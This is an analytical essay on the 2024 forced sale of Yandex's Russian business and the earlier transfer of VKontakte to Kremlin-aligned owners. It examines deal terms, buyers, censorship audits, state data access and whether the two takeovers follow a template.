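On August 10, 2023, after almost eighteen months of public silence about the war, Volozh called the invasion "barbaric" and said he was categorically against it. *Yandex founder Arkady Volozh condemns "barbaric Russian invasion of Ukraine"*, by Mironenko, includes the full text of his statement. Volozh wrote that he had spent the time since the invasion helping engineers leave Russia, and that he had reasons to stay silent until they were out. He addressed Yandex's compromises briefly, writing, "In hindsight, I understand some things could have been done differently."

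He also had practical reasons to speak. Journalists had just mocked his personal website for describing him as an Israeli businessman born in Kazakhstan, and his lawyers were asking the EU to lift its sanctions, which it did the following March (The Moscow Times, *EU Lifts Sanctions on Yandex Co-Founder Volozh*, 2024). The sale also seemed close to collapse, according to The Bell's *Volozh against the war*, so he may have thought he had less to lose.

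Speaking out was still risky. The banker Oleg Tinkov, the only other major Russian businessman to condemn the war so openly, says he afterwards had to sell his bank at a huge discount. The buyer was Potanin, who was trying to buy Yandex in 2023.

The Kremlin did not respond publicly to Volozh. One source told The Bell that taking Yandex by force would be harder than seizing Danone's dairies, because "nationalizing brains is very different." But Volozh's statement may have hurt the part of Yandex that was leaving Russia. Under the early plan, the Dutch parent would have received a broad license to use Yandex's technology for self-driving cars and cloud services. Mironenko wrote that the statement endangered this license and that the parties were now discussing temporary ones. The circular confirms that the parent got only temporary licenses, which ran out in 2024, but does not explain why.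 If Mironenko was right, the parent lost the broad license because Volozh's statement was treated as disloyal.

### The terms and the price

In September 2023 the board began new talks, this time to sell the whole Russian business. It signed an agreement on February 4, 2024, and announced it the next day. The price was 475 billion rubles, then about $5.2 billion. The businesses being sold brought in more than 95% of the group's revenue.

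A company from an "unfriendly" country could sell Russian assets only with the approval of a government commission. The commission's four members came from the presidential administration, the economy ministry, the finance ministry and the central bank, and all had to agree. They required the seller to get an appraisal from a recommended firm and accept no more than half the appraised value, a reduction called the mandatory exit discount.

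The appraised value of the Russian business must therefore have been at least 950 billion rubles. According to Yandex's announcement of the deal, the entire group, including the parts not for sale, was worth only 918 billion rubles ($10.2 billion) based on its Moscow Exchange share price over the previous three months. So the appraisal does not seem to have been unfairly low. The sellers lost out because of the discount, which mostly benefited the buyers rather than the state. The state's share was an "exit tax," which Forbes Russia said could be 10% and expected the buyers to pay in practice, Meduza reported.

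At its peak in 2021 Yandex was worth about $30 billion, almost six times the sale price. The group had lost about two thirds of that value by January 2024, and the discount then took roughly half of what was left. But the two losses are hard to separate, because investors in Moscow knew that the state might force a cheap sale or seize the company, and the share price presumably reflected that risk.

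Yandex got its cash in Chinese yuan outside Russia, a better arrangement than many foreign sellers got. The commission's guidelines usually required payment into a blocked Russian account, payment in rubles that had to stay in Russia, or a delay before the money went abroad.

The sale closed in two steps. The table combines Yandex's figures from the circular and from *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses* (2024). The cash and shares for the first closing are the totals minus the amounts for the second closing.

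| | First closing, May 17, 2024 | Second closing, July 15, 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the Russian business sold | About 68% | About 28% | About 96% |
| Cash | About $2.6 billion | About $180 million | $2.8 billion |
| Yandex's own shares | 67.6 million | 94.9 million | 162.5 million |

The Dutch parent gave up control at the first closing, but it also received more than 90% of its cash then, so it risked little money if the buyers failed to complete the second. The stakes sold at the two closings do not add up to 100%. Yandex set aside shares in the new Russian company for employees, which may explain part of the gap.

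### How the buyers paid in Yandex's own shares

The buyers paid almost half of the price in Class A shares of the seller, the Dutch parent. They had collected these shares from investors who held them through the Russian settlement system, in exchange for cash or shares in the new Russian company. The parent kept the returned shares in its treasury, where they no longer counted as outstanding, so this part of the deal was in effect a large share buyback.

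The parent had 361.6 million shares before the sale, based on the figures in its notice of the shareholder vote, and 199.0 million afterwards. An investor who had owned 1% of the parent and did nothing now owned about 1.8%, but of a company that had exchanged its Russian business for cash.

Paying partly in shares reduced the hard currency the buyers had to send abroad. It also meant that the discount affected shareholders differently. By July the dollar value of the price had risen to about $5.4 billion. The returned shares covered $2.6 billion of that, at about $16 each. The same shares had traded in Moscow at an average of about $28 in the three months before the deal. So the parent sold its Russian business at about half price, but also took back its own shares at a little over half their Moscow price. For investors who swapped their shares for shares in the Russian company, the two discounts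 roughly canceled out, and they kept a similar claim on the same business.

The investors who stayed with the Dutch parent bore most of the discount. Before the sale, their 55% of the group was worth about $5.6 billion at the Moscow price, nearly all of it from the Russian business. They got $2.8 billion in cash for their share of that business, before taxes and costs. Many were Western investors who had been unable to sell since Nasdaq halted trading.

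About 100 shareholders in Russia also objected to the exchange and sued the manager of the buyers' fund, saying it had offered them discriminatory terms, according to Reuters' *Yandex split finalised as Russian assets sold in $5.4 billion deal*.

### The buyers

The buyer was a new closed-end fund called Consortium.First. The circular lists five participants.

| Participant | Share of the fund | Background |
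|---|---|---|
| Senior managers of Yandex in Russia | 35% | Up to 50 people, none with more than 5% |
| Alexander Chachava | 25% | Venture capital investor and owner of the games company My.Games |
| Lukoil | 15% | Oil company |
| Pavel Prass | 15% | Owner of Infinitum, which keeps records and assets for investment funds |
| Alexander Ryazanov | 10% | Investor and former Gazprom executive |

The managers were the largest of the five participants, but the other four together held 65%. The fund planned to borrow a substantial part of the cash. Kudrin, whom the United States had sanctioned during the negotiations, was not on the list. Forbes reported that he might get 1.5% of the company instead of the 5% he had been promised.

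The contract suggests that the sellers worried about hidden buyers. Each participant had to be acting on its own behalf. The fund had to guarantee that it had named the beneficial owners correctly and confirm that it had no existing arrangement to resell the shares. For 12 months after the first closing, the participants could not sell their shares in Yandex or their stakes in the fund, with limited exceptions. Yandex hired an international investigations firm to check the participants, mainly for links to people under sanctions.

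The Bell wrote in *Yandex gets a new set of owners* that there was "little doubt" the named buyers were a front for others, including Kovalchuk. Its evidence was weaker than that wording suggests. Two unnamed sources told it they believed that at least some of the buyers were intermediaries, and two said that some of the earlier bidders may have represented Kovalchuk. It also pointed to business ties. Prass was a longtime associate of Kovalchuk, and Chachava had invested in startups with Vladimir Kiriyenko, the head of VK.

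Such ties are common among wealthy Russians and do not show whose money someone is using. Several news sites carried the story about Kovalchuk, but this adds little support because most of it goes back to joint reporting by The Bell and Meduza. However, their sources had predicted in July 2023 that the Kremlin would look for middlemen who were not under sanctions. Seven months later, the outside investors were Lukoil, a known candidate, and three people, Chachava, Prass and Ryazanov, who were not under sanctions and whom nobody had mentioned. Mironenko noted that none of the three had taken part in a comparable deal. Kovalchuk could not have bought openly, because he was under sanctions himself.

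The contract would not have prevented the plan these sources described. It ruled out existing arrangements to resell, but a buyer who only expected a call from the Kremlin after the 12 months had no arrangement to declare. The Dutch parent had little reason to check once it had been paid and had left Russia. Kovalchuk's involvement is plausible but unproven.

### What left Russia

The Dutch parent kept four young businesses. Nebius rented out computing power for AI, and Toloka supplied data for training AI models. Avride developed self-driving cars and delivery robots, and TripleTen taught people technical skills. The parent also kept some minority investments and a data center in Finland, which housed 2,800 AI chips at the end of 2023. About 1,300 of the group's more than 26,000 employees worked for the parent and these businesses, and many of those 1,300 had moved from Russia after the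 invasion.

To protect themselves against competition from these former colleagues, the buyers barred the parent for five years from hiring Yandex's employees or competing with its main businesses anywhere in the world. Because the parent's licenses were temporary, its engineers also had to replace technology that many of them had helped to build. In July 2024 Nebius (2024) said it expected to finish moving its cloud service to a new platform by the end of that year.

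In August 2024 shareholders approved renaming the parent Nebius Group. Volozh, who had lost control of Yandex in Russia, returned as its chief executive. The sale had increased his family's voting power in the parent because the buyers returned only one-vote Class A shares. The ten-vote Class B shares therefore rose from 52% of the votes to 69%, based on the share counts Nebius published after the August meeting. His family trust probably had a majority, since its part of the votes would have grown from 45% to about 59% if it still held the same shares as in 2022.

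Nebius started with about $2.5 billion in cash and no debt. Its shares trade on Nasdaq again, and the German finance site Börsennews listed them at $219.93 in May 2026. At that price, the company's 199.0 million shares as of July 2024 would be worth about $44 billion, well above the peak value of the old Yandex. The real figure is probably higher, because Nebius planned to issue more shares to pay for its growth. Investors who kept their shares have therefore gained far more than the discount cost them, but that gain came from the AI boom and does not make the 2024 terms any fairer.

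### A voluntary exit or a forced transfer

The sale can look like a voluntary exit because Volozh wanted to leave and holders of Class A shares approved it on March 7, 2024, in a vote separate from that of his family trust. ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise investors on how to vote, had recommended approval, according to Yandex's reminder to shareholders.

Western governments and companies had also made it very hard for Yandex to stay as it was. Yandex faced sanctions on its managers, its auditor had quit, and law firms and consultants had refused to work with it even where the sanctions allowed them to. In March 2023 Nasdaq's staff decided to remove Yandex from the exchange. A Nasdaq panel reversed the decision in June, but one of its conditions was that Yandex's Dutch parent complete the sale of its Russian business, which Moscow also wanted.

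But the vote is weak evidence of whether the owners were free to refuse. The circular warned them that if the sale failed, Russia might do to Yandex what it had done to Danone and Carlsberg. They were choosing between about half the value of their company and possibly nothing, and a well-informed investor could vote for the sale without thinking it fair. The board could not get a major international bank to say whether the price was fair. The buyers also held some Class A shares before the vote, so some votes in favor may have been their own.

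The board had considered eight other options, including keeping a minority stake, moving the parent company to Russia, and leaving things as they were. It rejected some because they would have taken too long or left the international businesses tied to Russia, and others because Russian or Western regulators were unlikely to approve them. Western pressure alone might have produced a similar split, but it would not have required the owners to sell at half price or get Putin's permission. They needed his personal consent because the group included a bank, and Interfax's *Yandex N.V. shareholders approve sale of Russian business to group of investors* reported that he had already given it by the time shareholders voted.

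The best evidence against a forced transfer is that the board rejected buyers whom Putin had reportedly approved, and the state did not seize the company. Yandex's sale therefore looks less coerced than NTV's takeover, if the test is what happens to an owner who refuses. But the board rejected only particular buyers, for reasons the Kremlin could understand, and kept looking for an acceptable one. It never tested how the state would respond to a refusal to sell at all.

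The owners left in large part because of Western sanctions. Russian rules meant that they got very little for the company and that the buyers had to be acceptable to the Kremlin. On balance the sale was a capture, whether or not Kovalchuk was behind it. Even if every buyer was acting for himself, they all had careers or fortunes in Russia that the state could threaten. The commission could also set them targets, such as keeping staff and the main lines of business. The Kremlin publicly welcomed the deal, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex NV Says Completed First Phase of Russian Divestment* (2024).

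Yandex's Dutch parent had probably lost some control over its Russian operations before anyone signed the sale agreement. The circular says, in a passage about legal risks, that the parent had recently had only "limited visibility" over those operations.

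## What changed at both firms under their new owners, up to December 2026

Boris Dobrodeev stayed in charge of VKontakte after Mail.ru bought out UCP, which had voted against him in June 2014. In 2016 he left to run Mail.ru itself. Andrei Rogozov, a developer who had joined VKontakte in Durov's time, ran the network until 2021, and Marina Krasnova succeeded him. So for seven years VKontakte had managers who knew the business, under an owner loyal to Putin but still a private businessman. Yandex's new owners have had the company for less than two and a half years, and outsiders know much less about some of them.

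### The 2021 transfer of VK

Usmanov's side left VK in December 2021, two months after the company changed its name from Mail.ru. It sold its stake in MF Technologies, a holding company with less than 5% of VK's shares but about 57% of the votes, to Sogaz, an insurer with links to Gazprom and to Yury Kovalchuk. Gazprom-Media, which owns NTV, bought a stake in MF Technologies at the same time. Sogaz and Gazprom-Media each ended up with 45% of the holding company, and the state corporation Rostec held the other 10%.

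Dobrodeev resigned the next day. Ten days later Sergei Kiriyenko's son Vladimir, until then an executive at the state telecom company Rostelecom, became chief executive.

The parties did not publish a price, so it is hard to tell how freely Usmanov sold. The deal replaced an owner who depended on the state's goodwill with companies that the state controlled or could easily direct. This brought VK much closer to nationalization, although other investors kept most of its shares.

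### User data and prosecutions

VK has to give user data to the FSB and the police on request because it is on a state register of services that pass information between users. *Not OK on VK* (2023), a study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, quotes VK's policy of storing Russian users' messages for six months and their other data for a year. Users abroad come under different rules.

Prosecutors relied on VKontakte pages in many extremism cases during the 2010s. In 2018 Maria Motuznaya, a 23-year-old from Barnaul in Siberia, went on trial over pictures she had saved to her page. The law obliged VKontakte to supply data that prosecutors could use, but many of these pages were public, so investigators needed the company mainly to link a page to a person, for instance through a phone number. In August 2018 VKontakte's owner, Mail.ru, called for an amnesty for people convicted over posts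 and reposts, and at the end of the year lawmakers reduced the penalty for a first offense.

It is difficult to say how much worse this became after Durov left. Citizen Lab describes several waves of users leaving VK for fear of surveillance and legal harassment, the first in the year of his departure. But users' fear doesn't show how often the company handed over data, and the evidence about Durov's own record before 2014 comes largely from Durov himself.

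### What VK blocks in Russia

Outsiders can measure blocking much better than they can measure demands for data. From April 17 to May 13, 2023, Citizen Lab compared what VK showed to visitors from Russia, Ukraine and Canada.

To avoid picking search terms themselves, the researchers used the titles of the most-read articles in the Russian, Ukrainian, Belarusian, Georgian, Chechen and Kazakh editions of Wikipedia, 708,346 in all. From each of the three countries, their software searched VK for videos, communities and people matching each title, running more than six million searches in total. VK sometimes returned too few results for no apparent reason, so the software repeated each search a day later and kept the higher count. When one country's count was lower than another's by more than chance could explain, the software downloaded both lists of results, opened whatever was missing from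 the shorter one and recorded the message VK displayed.

The researchers found nothing missing when they connected from Ukraine, though they had to find a connection that still reached VK because most Ukrainian internet providers block the whole site. In Canada, 2,613 videos were unavailable, nearly all of them sports and music that VK seems to have blocked over copyright. In Russia, 94,942 videos, 1,569 communities and 787 personal accounts were unavailable. One passage of the study gives 1,429 personal accounts, but its summary and table both give 787.

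VK hid the videos by blocking whoever had posted them, which hides everything that person or group has posted or will post. In a random sample of 30 videos that the researchers watched, about 43% concerned the war in Ukraine and about a quarter concerned Belarus, but the sample also included a lesson on judges in medieval Lithuania and a Ukrainian soccer match. Blocking whole accounts also makes the number of hidden videos a poor guide to how many people or groups VK blocked. One Belarusian news community had posted 23,265 of the videos, and one man who posted about the war had posted 19,061.

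Some of the blocked communities were apolitical. The search that turned up the most blocked communities was for neodymium magnets, which 72 of them were selling to people who wanted to tamper with their gas and water meters. Others arranged sham marriages or sold pills. But the blocked accounts included Alexei Navalny's team, the BBC's Ukrainian service and the Belarusian opposition newspaper Nasha Niva.

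VK almost always gave a legal reason for blocking content. The researchers found 336 different block messages, and all but one cited a Russian order. The exception was VK's handling of gay and transgender topics. If someone in Russia searched for communities or people with a word such as "LGBT" or "gay", VK returned no results and cited no order. The filter was crude, catching "gay" but not "gays" and hiding groups hostile to gay people along with the rest. It let through 17 sexual or obscene words, so it was not a general filter for adult content. Citizen Lab suggests that VK may have wanted to be able to show that it was complying with vague laws against "propaganda".

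The audit's most important limitation is that it finds only differences between countries. If VK deletes a post everywhere, the post is missing from all three lists and the comparison finds nothing. For example, in June 2023, after Yevgeny Prigozhin led his Wagner mercenaries in a mutiny, VK blocked his account and six others connected with Wagner, both in Russia and in Canada, although the Russian order it cited should have applied only in Russia. The researchers also searched without logging in and could not examine searches with 1,000 or more results. The most popular Ukrainian Wikipedia articles in early 2023 were often about the war, so the search terms probably led to a disproportionate number of videos about it.

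### Ownership or wartime law

Control of VK changed hands in December 2021 and Russia invaded Ukraine twelve weeks later, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two events. The dates on the orders VK cited are more useful. The table gives the rates Citizen Lab calculated.

| Period | Orders per day | Roughly one order every |
|---|---|---|
| March 2, 2014 to February 23, 2022 | 0.0271 | 37 days |
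| February 24 to October 31, 2022 | 0.826 | 29 hours |
| November 1, 2022 to April 28, 2023 | 0.200 | 5 days |

The rate of orders rose thirtyfold after the invasion. The true increase may have been smaller, because the researchers could find an order only if an account it covered still existed in 2023, and accounts covered by earlier orders had had more time to disappear.

The fall at the end of 2022 is better evidence of what drove the blocking rate than the rise is, because the rate dropped by three quarters while VK's owners and chief executive stayed the same. The state issued the orders, so the rate mostly measures how active the state was. The method also predates the new owners. The demand that blocked the second-largest number of videos, 12.6% of the total, dates from March 2015, when Usmanov's side controlled the company.

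The ten most common block messages account for 77% of the hidden videos, and all ten cite the Prosecutor General, whose office had threatened to block VKontakte over Navalny's group in 2014. Two of the ten carry the same number and the date February 24, 2022, and together account for 43% of the hidden videos. Citizen Lab could not find the text of that demand and presumed from the date that it concerned the invasion. But the file may be older, because its number contains the year 2020, while the numbers of the other 2022 demands on the list contain 2022. Mass protests broke out in Belarus in 2020, and the five communities with the most hidden videos all dealt with Belarus. This is only an inference from a file number, but if it is right, fewer videos were hidden because of the war than the date suggests.

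Most of the blocking the audit found therefore comes from the law and the state's use of it, and VK would probably have received the same demands under any owner. Ownership affects how a company responds to a demand. Durov published two demands and refused to comply, at least by his account. In March 2021, still under Usmanov, VK said in a press release that it was blocking an LGBT group because regulation was getting stricter. The keyword filter and the worldwide block on Wagner reflect the company's own choices, since no known order required either. These are a small part of what the researchers found, but the audit could not have detected what a loyal owner is most useful to the state for, such as deleting posts everywhere or quietly acting on a call from an official.

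### Yandex's shareholders since 2024

Yandex's buyers were free to sell their shares from May 17, 2025, a year after the first closing. They then began moving them out of the Consortium.First fund to hold them directly, according to Interfax's *Consortium. First closed-end investment fund participants to own shares in Yandex directly* (2025).

Interfax's *Yandex managers to get 35% Consortium.First following divestment* reported at the time of the deal that Alexander Ryazanov had joined the consortium through a company called Meridian-Servis. On May 26, 2025, nine days after the deal's first anniversary, he sold Meridian-Servis to Catalytic People, a joint venture between Vladimir Potanin's holding company and T-Technologies, which owns Oleg Tinkov's former bank. The sale gave Potanin 9.95% of Yandex, Reuters reported. Yandex's board had turned him down in 2023 because he was under sanctions.

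This resale is the best evidence so far for the 2023 reports that the Kremlin wanted middlemen who would later resell. Those reports named Kovalchuk, not Potanin, so they were at most half right. But Ryazanov had bought at about half the appraised value and may simply have taken his profit on the first day he could. Either way, the sellers' precautions kept Potanin out for only about a year.

By July 2025 Yandex's managers held 16.3% of the company, a firm belonging to Alexander Chachava held 16.03% and Catalytic People held 9.89%, according to a Yandex announcement. Free-float shares, which anyone can buy on the exchange, made up 29.8%, almost twice the 15.3% given in Yandex's *Shareholder Structure* (2024). Yandex pointed out that nobody had a controlling stake. But it said "major shareholders" held 66.58% in total, and the three it named held only 42.22%. Major shareholders not named in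 the announcement therefore held about 24% together, more than any single holder it named.

These percentages also don't show who can decide what. The managers kept special shareholder rights from the 2024 restructuring. Yandex has also issued three preferred shares, each the only one of its type, and Sberbank's golden share was likewise a single share. According to Yandex's *Annual Report — 2025* (2026), the company's charter also provides for "B" directors, whose nominees must pass a check of their reputation and independence during a "special rights period".

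### The Kalin stake

A shareholder's name on a disclosure can reveal little, as Alexander Kalin's stake in Yandex shows. Kalin, a former head of the brokerage Alor, appeared as a shareholder in August 2025 with 6.51% of Yandex's capital and 6.8% of the votes, and left on November 11, 2026, according to Kommersant's *Бывший глава брокера «Алор» Калин вышел из капитала «Яндекса»* (2026). His stake passed to Andrei Mordavchenkov and Olga Bulantseva, who each own 26% of the company Sozidanie ("Creation").

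Sozidanie holds its interest in Yandex indirectly. It owns half of Alternative Investments, which owns almost all of AS Audit. AS Audit owns two asset managers, TKB Investment Partners and Progressive Investment Ideas, which hold the Yandex shares. Kalin used the same companies. Before the sale, he owned all of Sozidanie and held the other half of Alternative Investments himself, according to CNews' *Новый акционер «Яндекса» не продержался и двух лет* (2026).

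Kommersant did not name the owners of the other 48% of Sozidanie or of the second half of Alternative Investments. Bulantseva and Mordavchenkov together own 52% of Sozidanie, and CNews reported that they have an agreement on how to run it, so they can control that company. But if they own nothing else in the chain, they are entitled to only 26% of its profit (52% of one half), and other people are entitled to the rest.

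Even that may overstate what the two of them own. In July 2025 Yandex said that a closed-end fund called Argonaut had transferred its minority stake to two other closed-end funds, each with less than 5%. A month later Kalin emerged as the owner of two asset managers with about 6.5% between them. The dates and sizes are consistent with these being the same shares. If they are, the asset managers may vote them on behalf of the funds' undisclosed investors. In that case Kalin owned only the companies that vote the shares, as his successors do now, and the beneficial owners could have stayed the same or changed several times.

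More than two years after the sale, outsiders still could not list the people who own Yandex. This evidence does not establish that the Kremlin is behind the stake, and a shareholder with 6.8% of the votes has little influence in a company with several larger holders.

### Sanctions and drone strikes

On November 16, 2026, the European Union sanctioned Chachava, and he left Yandex's board the same day. Interfax's *Александр Чачава вышел из совета директоров "Яндекса"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the sanctions did not extend to Yandex or its subsidiaries and that its managers would keep running it as usual.

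The EU gave two reasons for sanctioning Chachava, according to CNews' *Из совета директоров «Яндекса» под давлением санкций ЕС вышел ИТ-бизнесмен Чачава* (2026). He owned part of Yandex, which brings the Russian government considerable revenue, and his company O23 was a major shareholder in the online store Ozon, which the EU accuses of selling military and dual-use goods. The EU had sanctioned Volozh in 2022 largely over what Yandex showed its readers, but by 2026 it treated owning a large part of a company that pays a lot of tax as sufficient grounds.

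Chachava had qualified as a buyer in 2024 partly because he was not under sanctions, but owning Yandex then helped to get him sanctioned. CNews reported that he had already begun to sell his Russian assets. If he also sells his Yandex stake, a sixth of the company, few wealthy foreigners could or would buy it.

A month earlier, between October 8 and 11, 2026, Ukrainian drones had damaged three of Yandex's six data centers. The attacks disrupted search, maps, taxis, food delivery, email and banking, as well as government agencies and retailers that rent Yandex's servers. On October 14 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said his ministry had helped find "additional sites for relocating key systems", according to The Moscow Times' *Government Says It Helped Yandex Migrate Systems After Data Center Attacks* (2026). Yandex responded that it had been building its own backup capacity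 at independent sites for many years.

Almost any government would help a bombed company that banks and supermarkets depend on, so the offer is not a sign of capture. Yandex's answer suggests that it did not want to look dependent on the state. But if some of its key systems now run at sites the ministry arranged, whoever controls those sites could later make demands of the company. Neither Yandex nor the ministry identified the sites.

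### Messages, taxi rides and homes

Both companies also run services that collect far more about a person than a search engine or public page does. VK launched a messenger called Max in March 2025. That June, Putin signed a law creating a national messenger linked to government services, and the government chose Max. In August, regulators began to restrict calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, Max's two main rivals. From September, every new phone sold in Russia had to come with Max installed.

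Max launched without end-to-end encryption, which would have stopped VK from reading users' messages. The security services therefore didn't have to fight VK for encryption keys the way they had fought Telegram. This is the clearest benefit to the state of having its friends control VK. A law can force a company to hand over data, but it can't easily make a reluctant company build a messenger, promote it and leave out a feature that users want. By late 2026 Max had become a normal channel for Russian media. The websites of Kommersant, Interfax and CNews all offered a Max channel, though they still linked to Telegram too.

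The FSB's access to Yandex's taxi data came from a law that took effect before the company changed owners. Since September 1, 2023, taxi services have had to give the FSB round-the-clock access to their order databases. Yandex, which runs Russia's largest taxi service, still had its Dutch parent at the time. In 2011 Yandex's lawyers could at least read the FSB's request about Navalny's donors. With standing access to a database, the agency can look up who rode where without telling the company whom it is interested in, so the company has no request to object to.

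In 2025 Russian media reported that a court had fined Yandex for refusing to give the FSB similar access to data from its smart-home system. The report is uncertain without the court's ruling, which would show what the FSB wanted and whether Yandex later gave in. If it is accurate, Yandex was still resisting some data demands a year after Russian investors took over, which would be evidence against the idea that the new owners comply with everything. Access to smart-home data could affect many people, because Yandex says 19.3 million people a month talk to its voice assistant, Alice, through devices in their homes.

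Many Russians also now use AI through Alice. Yandex reported that 36 million people a month chatted with it at the end of 2025, and 46.5 million saw its instant answers in Yandex's search engine. The audits of Yandex from 2021 and earlier compared lists of links, so they can't show what these answers contain. Alice has tended to avoid politics since Yandex gave it a large language model in 2023. Such refusals are easy to count but hard to interpret, because a company might choose them out of fear of the Kremlin or simply to avoid controversy. They also began before the sale. A model that answered confidently about a Moscow street protest in one language but declined in another would be better evidence of political pressure.

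### What stayed the same

Yandex's business is much the same under its new owners. It still runs more than 100 services, including all the main ones it had before the sale. Its revenue rose from 798 billion rubles in 2023 to 1,095 billion in 2024 and 1,441 billion in 2025, and its share of the Russian search market rose from 63.8% in 2023 to 69.3% in 2025. Revenue growth slowed from 54% in 2023 to 32% in 2025 and 22% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Yandex's *Яндекс объявляет финансовые результаты за I квартал 2026 года* (2026), but a company that dominates its market tends to slow under any owner. At the end of October 2026, Yandex withdrew its forecast for the year because of the drone strikes, as The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026) reported.

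The managers stayed too. Artem Savinovsky, chief executive since April 2024, has worked in the group since 2004, and the corporate secretary held the same position at the Dutch parent. The new owners probably kept them deliberately, because Yandex's value lies in its engineers and the people they are willing to work for. With the same managers in place, a user, or an investor who looked only at the accounts, would have had trouble noticing that the company had changed owners.

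Yandex paid about 60.5 billion rubles in dividends during 2025, roughly an eighth of the agreed sale price. Unlike typical raiders, its new owners have good reason to keep the company growing.

In its report for 2011, Yandex warned shareholders about politically motivated takeovers. The table of key risks in its report for 2025 has ten entries, including sanctions, taxes, interest rates and a shortage of taxi drivers and couriers. Yandex rates claims by regulators "in foreign jurisdictions" as a high risk, but the table has no entry for political pressure at home. American disclosure rules encouraged the earlier candor, and they no longer apply to Yandex.

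## Whether the two takeovers form a template

A template would be a procedure that officials could apply to another company and expect to work. VKontakte and Yandex both ended up with owners acceptable to the Kremlin, but that alone doesn't show that anyone followed a procedure. The table compares the two cases.

| | VKontakte | Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Protests over the December 2011 election, later those in Kyiv | Plans to list in New York and coverage of the Georgian war, both in 2008 |
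| First known demand | Close opposition groups | Show only approved news sources on the home page |
| Main levers | A criminal case, a quarrel between shareholders, the threat of a block | Content laws and ownership bills; after 2022, exit rules and the risk of seizure |
| Buyer | Mail.ru, part-owned by Usmanov | Yandex's managers and four outside investors |
| Price | $1.47 billion for UCP's 48%; unknown for Durov's 12% | About $5.4 billion, at most half the appraised value |
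| Founder's fate | Lost his job, left Russia, kept Telegram | Resigned under EU sanctions, now runs Nebius |
| Time from first demand to final sale | Two years and nine months | Almost 16 years |

Officials first asked for influence over what users saw in both cases. The founder refused or bargained, and kept control for a time with help from people the Kremlin trusted. Usmanov's company lent Durov its votes, while Voloshin and Sberbank reassured officials about Yandex. A crisis over Ukraine then weakened each founder, and Russian buyers took over. In each case, one buyer soon resold to a more prominent one (Tavrin after four months, Ryazanov after a year). Each founder left with a newer business that he could run from abroad.

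Durov fought for about a year, mostly with other shareholders, from UCP's purchase in April 2013 until his dismissal. Volozh and his colleagues bargained with the state for more than fifteen years. The distribution of votes explains much of this difference in pace. Most of Durov's voting majority came from shares that Mail.ru owned and let him vote, so a buyer the Kremlin could accept already owned 40% of the company. At Yandex, the ten-vote shares lost their extra votes when sold, so nobody could buy control on the market. Officials had to change the rules instead, which takes longer.

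Yandex's owners had to sell even though the company had given the FSB the details of Navalny's donors, dropped unregistered outlets from its home page and accepted the Public Interest Foundation. Durov refused to comply, at least by his own account, and lost his company in under three years. Compliance may have delayed Volozh's loss of Yandex, although his votes would have delayed it somewhat anyway.

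### A plan or a scramble

Some observers think the state has a method for such takeovers. A Moscow columnist for bne IntelliNews compared the state's growing hold on the internet to its recovery of the oil industry after the Yukos case. Yorke (2014), in *State-led coercive takeovers in Putin's Russia*, makes a more careful version of this argument using cases in oil, gas and engineering. He argues that Russia's leaders were trying to develop the economy and protect the state's sovereignty, and that officials' greed does not explain the takeovers. Two of the oil companies he studied, Russneft and Bashneft, went to private businessmen whom the Kremlin apparently found more acceptable than the old owners. In his account, institutions limited how much force the state could use, so it preferred to bargain with each owner.

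Yorke's theory describes well what happened to Yandex ten years later. He submitted his thesis in April 2014, the month VKontakte dismissed Durov, so he could not have fitted it to Yandex's sale.

Other scholars describe something less orderly. For *Threats to Property Rights in Russia* (2012), Gans-Morse interviewed 90 businesspeople, lawyers and security specialists and surveyed 301 firms in eight cities. He found that gangsters had largely stopped threatening ordinary firms and that officials had become the main danger. Some attacks came from the top of the state, while in others lower officials acted for themselves or for businessmen who paid them. *Corporate raiding and the role of the state in Russia* (Rochlitz 2014) examined 312 raids between 1999 and 2010 and found that state agencies increasingly took part. The political scientist Stanislav Markus, whose work Yorke discusses, argued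 that government departments were so poorly coordinated that one might prey on companies while another tried to help them grow.

The pressure on Yandex in 2019 looks a lot like what Markus described. The FSB wanted Yandex's encryption keys while a deputy prime minister promised to protect the company, and the communications minister opposed a bill that had backing in parliament. *Property rights in Russia after 2009* (2020), a study of raiding and corruption, suggests how the Kremlin could benefit from such disorder. It cites observers who think Putin may have deliberately kept the security services competing because this let him act as the final judge of their disputes.

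Sberbank's behavior is some of the best evidence for a scramble. Yandex chose the bank to hold its golden share in 2009 partly because the bank had no internet interests. *What's Behind Russia's New Offensive Against the Internet Economy?* (Prokopenko, 2019) reports that by the autumn of 2018 Sberbank was trying to get 30% of Yandex, supposedly to protect it from competitors and the state. The news alone cut Yandex's market value by $1.8 billion, and Volozh declined to negotiate. Sberbank's head, German Gref, wanted to build a Russian Amazon. In July 2019 the bank announced a partnership with Mail.ru, Yandex's main rival in taxis and food delivery, and a few days later Gorelkin introduced his bill to limit foreign ownership.

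A federal official suggested to Prokopenko that Gref could easily have been behind the bill, while several other sources named Sergei Kiriyenko. But Stanovaya describes Gref as arguing that year for keeping Yandex private. Gref may have changed his position, or one of these accounts may be wrong, since none of them is based on documents. Still, a state bank with commercial ambitions was among those pressuring Yandex, and its interests differed from the FSB's.

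A long-standing plan to take Yandex is also hard to reconcile with the company's 2011 listing, when officials let foreigners buy a large part of it. In 2023 Putin reportedly approved four buyers for Yandex, but the deal fell through. VKontakte's two big shareholders fought each other in court in 2014. No one has produced a document for either company like the contract in which Gusinsky traded NTV for his freedom.

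Chance is a poor explanation too, because both struggles ended with owners the Kremlin found acceptable. The evidence best fits a Kremlin that had a fairly constant aim, to keep independent people from controlling what Russians read, and enough power to block any outcome it disliked. Businessmen and agencies chose the methods and timing, and the Kremlin approved the result. This was less than a plan, though it might have looked like one to an owner under pressure.

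### More central control since 2023

Company seizures have since become more organized. The economist Andrei Yakovlev argues in IStories' *Why the Current Wave of Nationalization in Russia* (2025) that until 2022 most seizures looked like "a dispute between economic entities", a phrase Putin had used about NTV. One businessman would bring in men in uniform, take a rival's company and share the spoils with them. Since 2023 prosecutors have argued instead that the owner endangers national security, and a seizure needs approval from the top of the government.

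The new procedure is much faster. The Magomedov brothers lost the transport company Fesco five years after their arrest, whereas the state got the shares of the gold producer Yuzhuralzoloto two weeks after filing its lawsuit. In 2024 prosecutors transferred property worth almost 2.4 trillion rubles to the state, about five times the agreed price of Yandex. The state usually passes such companies on to loyal owners.

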